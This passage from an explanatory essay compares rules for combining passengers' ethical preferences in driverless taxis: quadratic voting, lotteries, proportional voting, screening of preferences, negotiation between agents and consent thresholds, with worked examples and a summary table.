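Quadratic voting gives people a reason to spread their votes, because the points needed for an issue rise with the square of the votes cast on it. Suppose a woman cares twice as much about one issue as about another, and an extra vote is equally likely to change the result on either. If each of her 100 points gave her one vote, she would do best to put them all on the more important issue. Under quadratic voting she does best with about nine votes on that issue and four on the other, so her votes roughly reflect her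 concern. Lalley and Weyl proved that, if voters agree on how likely an extra vote is to change the result, a squared price is the only one that always leads to the choice with the greatest total benefit. Their proof is for votes bought with money, whereas points show only how much an issue matters to someone compared with the other issues on the ballot.

Suppose the student, the nurse and the retired man each have 100 points for three questions about a city's driverless taxis.

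| Question | Student | Nurse | Retired man | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the ethics setting from 50 to 60? | 8 for (64 points) | 3 against (9) | 4 against (16) | passes by 1 |
| Keep to 20 mph near schools? | 6 for (36 points) | 3 against (9) | 4 against (16) | fails by 1 |
| Allow taxis in residential streets at night? | no votes | 9 for (81 points) | 8 against (64) | passes by 1 |

With one vote each, the student would lose the first question by two to one. She wins it with points because she cares more about it than the other two voters do, but she then has too few points left to win the second. To win both, she would need eight votes on each, which would take 128 points. With the 1-to-7 rating, she could give both questions a 7, because a high rating on one doesn't limit her rating on the other.

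The trade-off disappears if the ballot asks only about the ethics setting. Leftover points are then worthless, so even a passenger who cares very little has no reason to save any. Everyone spends all 100 points and casts ten votes, which is the same as having one vote each. Georgescu and colleagues make the same observation about a single election in which each voter has one credit.

A taxi company could create a trade-off by putting temperature and music on the ballot too, but a passenger who feels the cold would then have to choose between being warm and having a say in who gets hurt. It may be better to let people save votes for later, as the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005 for committees that meet repeatedly. A regular passenger could save votes on most rides and use them on the few that matter most to them, but this would not help a visitor who takes only one taxi from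 the airport.

Quadratic voting is also open to deals between voters. Suppose one friend wants to cast eight votes on the ethics setting and the other eight on the speed limit, and neither cares about the other's issue. Voting separately, they would spend 64 points each. If each casts four votes on both issues, the totals are the same but each spends only 32. Georgescu and colleagues analyse deals like this, where the totals stay the same, nobody spends more points and somebody spends fewer. They consider collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting. Two friends sharing a taxi with a stranger could easily agree on such a deal.

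Their analysis also covers a single vote with more than two options, such as settings of 20, 50 and 90. In such a vote, a voter can sometimes gain by putting another option ahead of their favourite, for instance when the favourite can't win. So although exaggerating uses up a voter's points, a point budget doesn't ensure honest answers.

### Lotteries

A lottery gives everyone the same chance to decide. At the start of the ride, the taxi could pick one passenger at random and use that person's setting. The 10-year-old's 90, the 40-year-old's 50 and the 78-year-old's 20 would each have a one-in-three chance of being used.

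If the car picks one passenger by lottery and follows that passenger's setting, nobody can gain by misreporting. A passenger's answer matters only if the car picks them, and in that case they would want the answer to be true. A lottery also serves one of Van Parijs's aims, which is to stop a large age group from always outvoting a smaller one. But it ignores how strongly people feel, and it doesn't protect the child, whose setting is the only one of the three that makes the car swerve in the usual crash.

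*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* tested a related method in a simulation, using the answers of 289 people who had chosen between imaginary patients. The eight types of patient were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had skin cancer in remission or were otherwise healthy. An earlier method had combined everyone's answers into one fixed score for each type. Among patients who drank rarely and were otherwise healthy, a 30-year-old scored 1 and a 70-year-old scored 0.07.

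The new method estimated how preferences varied among the 289 people. Each time a patient and donor joined the exchange, it drew a set of preferences at random from that range and used it to rank the patients who might receive the donor's kidney. The simulation ran each method 50 times over five years. On a scale from 1 (the most preferred type of recipient) to 8 (the least preferred), the median was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with fixed scores, and 4.06 when all patients counted equally. Each method found kidneys for about 62% of patients, so the random draws did not reduce the number of transplants.

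With fixed scores, patients of the most popular type almost always got a kidney. Less popular types had a better chance with random draws, because some draws favoured them. The study measured how well each match fitted the randomly drawn preferences, and only the new method used those preferences to choose matches. The new method's better ranking therefore shows only that it follows the preferences it draws, not that the 289 people would have been happier with it.

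A kidney exchange also makes many matches, so a group that loses one draw will probably win others, but a passenger in a crash can't count on another chance.

### Proportional voting at a traffic light

A proportional rule lets every vote affect each decision without leaving anything to chance. *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) compared proportional and majority voting at a simulated crossing of two one-way roads. Every five seconds, the drivers approaching the crossing voted on whether the traffic light should aim for fewer stops or shorter waits for everyone. One program scored each possible action by how well it would reduce stops, and another by how well it would reduce waiting.

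Under majority voting, the light used only the scores for the winning aim. Under proportional voting, it averaged the two sets of scores, weighted by each aim's share of the votes. Suppose 60% of drivers want fewer stops, and the program for stops gives 0.55 to leaving the light as it is and 0.45 to changing it. The other 40% want shorter waits, and the program for waits gives 0.1 to leaving the light as it is and 0.9 to changing it. Majority voting leaves the light as it is, but proportional voting changes it, because the weighted average is 0.63 for changing it and 0.37 for leaving it.

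The smaller group wins here because much more is at stake for its aim at that moment. The programs estimate those stakes, so drivers don't have to report how much they care and can't gain votes by exaggerating. A similar rule in a car would need a good estimate of what each passenger stood to lose.

The simulated drivers were split evenly between the two aims, though the split among those voting changed from moment to moment. Korecki and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times at each of six levels of traffic. Proportional voting did better overall at four levels and equally well at one. In the heaviest traffic, with 32 cars on each road, it produced fewer stops but longer waits. Both voting methods avoided the extremes of following a single aim. The program designed only to reduce stops never changed the light, so cars on one road waited forever, while the program designed only to reduce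 waiting changed it constantly.

The study simulated one crossing, with two aims and an even split of opinion, and assumed that voters were honest. Only approaching drivers could vote, so the simulation left out pedestrians. For a taxi's ethics setting, the nearest equivalent of proportional voting is the plain mean, but passengers can manipulate it, and it can give a minority less than its share.

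### Is chance acceptable in a crash?

If a passenger's setting were drawn at random before a ride, the passenger would know it in advance, and an adult who disliked it could get out. A last-second coin toss over who dies gives nobody a choice, but it can include the pedestrian.

*Recognize Everyone's Interests* (Scharding, 2020) lists four possible policies for crashes in which somebody has to die: kill fewer people, protect passengers, show equal concern for survival, and recognise everyone's interests. One way to show equal concern is to give everyone the same chance of surviving. In the usual crash, the car could do this by swerving 58% of the time and otherwise driving on. Each passenger and the pedestrian would then have a 29% chance of dying, but the expected number of deaths would rise from 0.7 to 1.17.

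People have long disagreed about whether equal chances are worth extra deaths. *Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) describes the case in which two parties have equally strong claims to avoid a serious harm, but saving one would have a slightly better result. Standard cost-benefit analysis gives no value to fair chances, so it always favors the better result, however small the difference. The philosopher John Taurek took the opposite view and argued for tossing a coin even when the choice is between saving one person and saving five.

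Few people agree with Taurek. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) reports a study in which only 2 of 109 participants would toss a coin to decide whether to save one life or five. Participants tended to prefer a coin toss when choosing between two infants, one expected to live 40 years and the other 41. Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) also found support for deciding at random in dilemmas such as whether a car should hit a motorcyclist with a helmet or one without. People who answer a poll on a robotics website are not typical of the public, but their answers fit the same pattern, since the car hits one person either way in that dilemma.

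Choosing at random therefore seems easiest to accept for breaking ties, which is how Contissa and colleagues use it in their ethical knob. It is hard to justify when one manoeuvre would clearly kill more people than another.

### Screening preferences instead of people

Mill wanted to give better judges more votes. Savulescu and colleagues would instead check the quality of the preferences, regardless of who holds them. Their method is for public policy, so it could help set a fleet-wide rule but not settle a disagreement during one ride.

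Policymakers begin with a large survey and remove results that seem unreliable, such as preferences that change with the wording or order of the questions. They also check that respondents understood the question and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they compare what people say with what they do. Some virtual reality studies, for example, found people more willing to sacrifice a few to save many than their answers to written dilemmas suggested.

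The policymakers then compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories and existing guidelines. They have strong reason to follow a preference that fits several theories, but none to follow one that conflicts with most reasonable theories, however popular it is. Citizens' juries can discuss the issues before the experts do, and the resulting policy still has to go through the normal democratic process.

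Savulescu and colleagues test the public preferences found in the Moral Machine results against three ethical theories. Utilitarianism aims for the greatest total well-being. Contractualism, in the form they use, asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. Kantian ethics, as they apply it, forbids treating people differently because of personal features. They discard the preference for saving women over men because all three theories reject it, and keep the preference for saving more lives because utilitarianism and contractualism both support it.

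Utilitarianism favours the young and contractualism plausibly does too, but the Kantian view rules out considering age. Savulescu and colleagues leave the question open, but suggest that perhaps only large age differences should count. A car might then save a 10-year-old rather than an 80-year-old, but choose at random between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

This method removes prejudice without taking away anyone's vote. To apply it to preference vectors, designers could delete the number for victims' sex from every voter's vector and count all voters equally.

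Screening risks letting the screeners' own values decide the result. Savulescu and colleagues warn that policymakers might choose theories that match their existing opinions, and that relying on philosophers' intuitions could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Looking for agreement among several theories helps, but somebody still has to choose the theories. If the panel had added another theory that ruled out distinctions by age, the count would have been two against two.

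The choice of reliability tests also affects which preferences are removed. Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine data as fairly robust, partly because written and illustrated versions of the dilemmas gave the same results. But in Bigman and Gray's surveys, most people chose to treat young and old equally when they had that option. A panel that included this option in its tests might have removed the preference for the young at the first stage. Panels should therefore publish which preferences they removed and why, so that others can challenge those decisions.

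### Negotiation between agents

Another approach is to have software negotiate for each person, as the service robot did for Alice and Bob. *Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!* (Memon, Scoccia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two self-driving cars competing for the nearest parking space at a hospital. Each car is carrying a passenger with an emergency and has a profile that ranks that passenger's ethical principles by importance.

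The cars exchange offers about who should park where. Each car judges an offer by which of its passenger's principles the offer would violate. One tactic protects the most important principles, and another minimizes the number violated. If the cars can't agree, they ignore both passengers' profiles and follow the traffic rules.

Suppose one passenger has chest pains and another has a broken wrist. If the second passenger's profile puts people in greater danger first, her car gives up the space to the other car. The passenger with chest pains gets priority without having a larger vote, and the other gives way because of her own principles. This comes closer to what people want from concern weights than a rating does, because priority depends on how urgent each passenger's need is rather than on how concerned they say they are.

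It works less well when people are selfish or dishonest. The woman with the broken wrist, like Alice with the robot, could have ranked her own needs first and kept her claim to the space. She could also have claimed to have chest pains. Considerate and honest passengers would therefore tend to lose to selfish or dishonest ones. Memon and colleagues had not yet built the system, so they had no results showing how often this would happen.

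Another difficulty arises if all three passengers must consent to any change in the ethics setting. Suppose the default is 50. The child wants a higher setting, the 78-year-old wants a lower one, and the 40-year-old is satisfied, so the setting stays at 50. Any default from 20 to 90 would also stay in place, because every change would move the setting further from what either the child or the 78-year-old wants. In practice, whoever chose the default would have decided the result. The passengers could agree on a change only by trading it for something else, such as the choice of route.

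Negotiation among several people is also at an early stage. Reichert and colleagues note that earlier work on negotiating over ethical preferences, for example about who should use a lift, handled only two users at a time. Autili and colleagues list negotiation among many parties as an open problem in their research agenda and say they offer no concrete solution.

In Autili and colleagues' drone example, more frequent monitoring flights produce better environmental data but disturb wildlife and intrude on the privacy of people nearby. They argue that negotiation itself raises ethical questions, such as who takes part, who represents them and what they have to reveal. They also ask how a system could keep learning people's preferences without letting anyone manipulate it, and how it could account for people who are affected but can't take part. Pedestrians are in that position when a taxi's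 passengers negotiate. An agent could represent pedestrians in general, but somebody would have to write its profile.

### Consent thresholds

A consent threshold takes into account which settings people can accept, as well as which one they want. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, each voter says how good each option is and whether it is acceptable. An option passes if a large enough share of voters accept it, so several options may pass, or none.

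Suppose a taxi offers settings in steps of 10. The child accepts anything from 50 to 100, the 40-year-old accepts 30 to 70, and the 78-year-old accepts 0 to 50. If at least half of the voters must accept a setting, those from 30 to 70 pass. If all three must accept it, only 50 passes.

A majority threshold does not protect minorities, so the paper also considers a veto. A group can block an option if none of its members accept it and they all rank it low enough, with the cutoff depending on the group's size. If 30% of a city's residents mainly walk, they can block an option that none of them accept if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. For example, if there are 11 possible settings from 0 to 100 and these residents all prefer higher settings, they can block 0, 10 and 20, even if everyone else accepts them.

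The veto gives pedestrians protection in a fleet-wide vote without giving them extra votes. It could also protect children, but only if they or a guardian took part and their group was large enough. A group that made up 5% of voters couldn't block even the worst of the 11 settings.

The veto blocks an option only if everyone in a group strongly dislikes it, so it can let through options that hardly anyone likes. A combined version requires majority support and gives larger minorities a stronger veto. If everyone else accepted a setting of 30, the city's walkers could block that as well.

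*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* compares these rules on several data sets, including 60 tests based on the Moral Machine and 60 on a kidney survey. In all 120, the veto alone passed at least one option that most voters had not accepted. The majority threshold alone passed an option that a minority should have been able to block in 37 of the kidney tests and none of the Moral Machine tests. The combined version avoided both problems every time. In the Moral Machine tests, the researchers generated each country's approvals with a formula, so the results don't show which settings real people would accept.

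The paper assumes that voters are honest and leaves strategic voting to later work. Exaggerating can leave a voter worse off. If the 78-year-old claims to accept only 0 to 20, then 30 and 40 lose their majority and only the higher settings of 50, 60 and 70 pass. But if a setting needs everyone's consent, the same claim blocks every setting, and the passenger may gain if the company's default is low. Strong feelings affect the result only if they lead people to refuse an option or rank it near the bottom.

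Consent thresholds also don't choose the final setting. If every setting from 30 to 70 passes, the taxi still needs another rule to pick one. The company could use a citywide consent threshold to set the range and then take the median of the passengers' settings within it.

| Alternative | Protection of children | Response to intensity | Resistance to misreporting | People outside the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
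| Fixed protections and guardians | Strong in ordinary traffic, weak once a crash is unavoidable | None | Strong, because passengers' answers can't change the limit | Included if the limit covers everyone |
| Quadratic voting | None unless children or guardians have points | Strong with several issues, none with one | Moderate, but groups can make deals | Included only in a fleet-wide vote |
| Lotteries and proportional rules | None | None for lotteries; possible for proportional rules if the car can estimate stakes | Strong for lotteries, weak for averages | Included only in a fleet-wide vote |
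| Screening preferences | Depends on the theories the screeners use | Little | Moderate, since it removes unreliable answers but may miss deliberate lies | Included if the survey is representative |
| Negotiation between agents | Depends on the profiles | Strong for urgent needs | Weak, because people can lie about needs and values | Unsolved |
| Consent thresholds | Possible through a veto if the group is large enough | Limited to refusals and low rankings | Uncertain | Included only in a fleet-wide vote |
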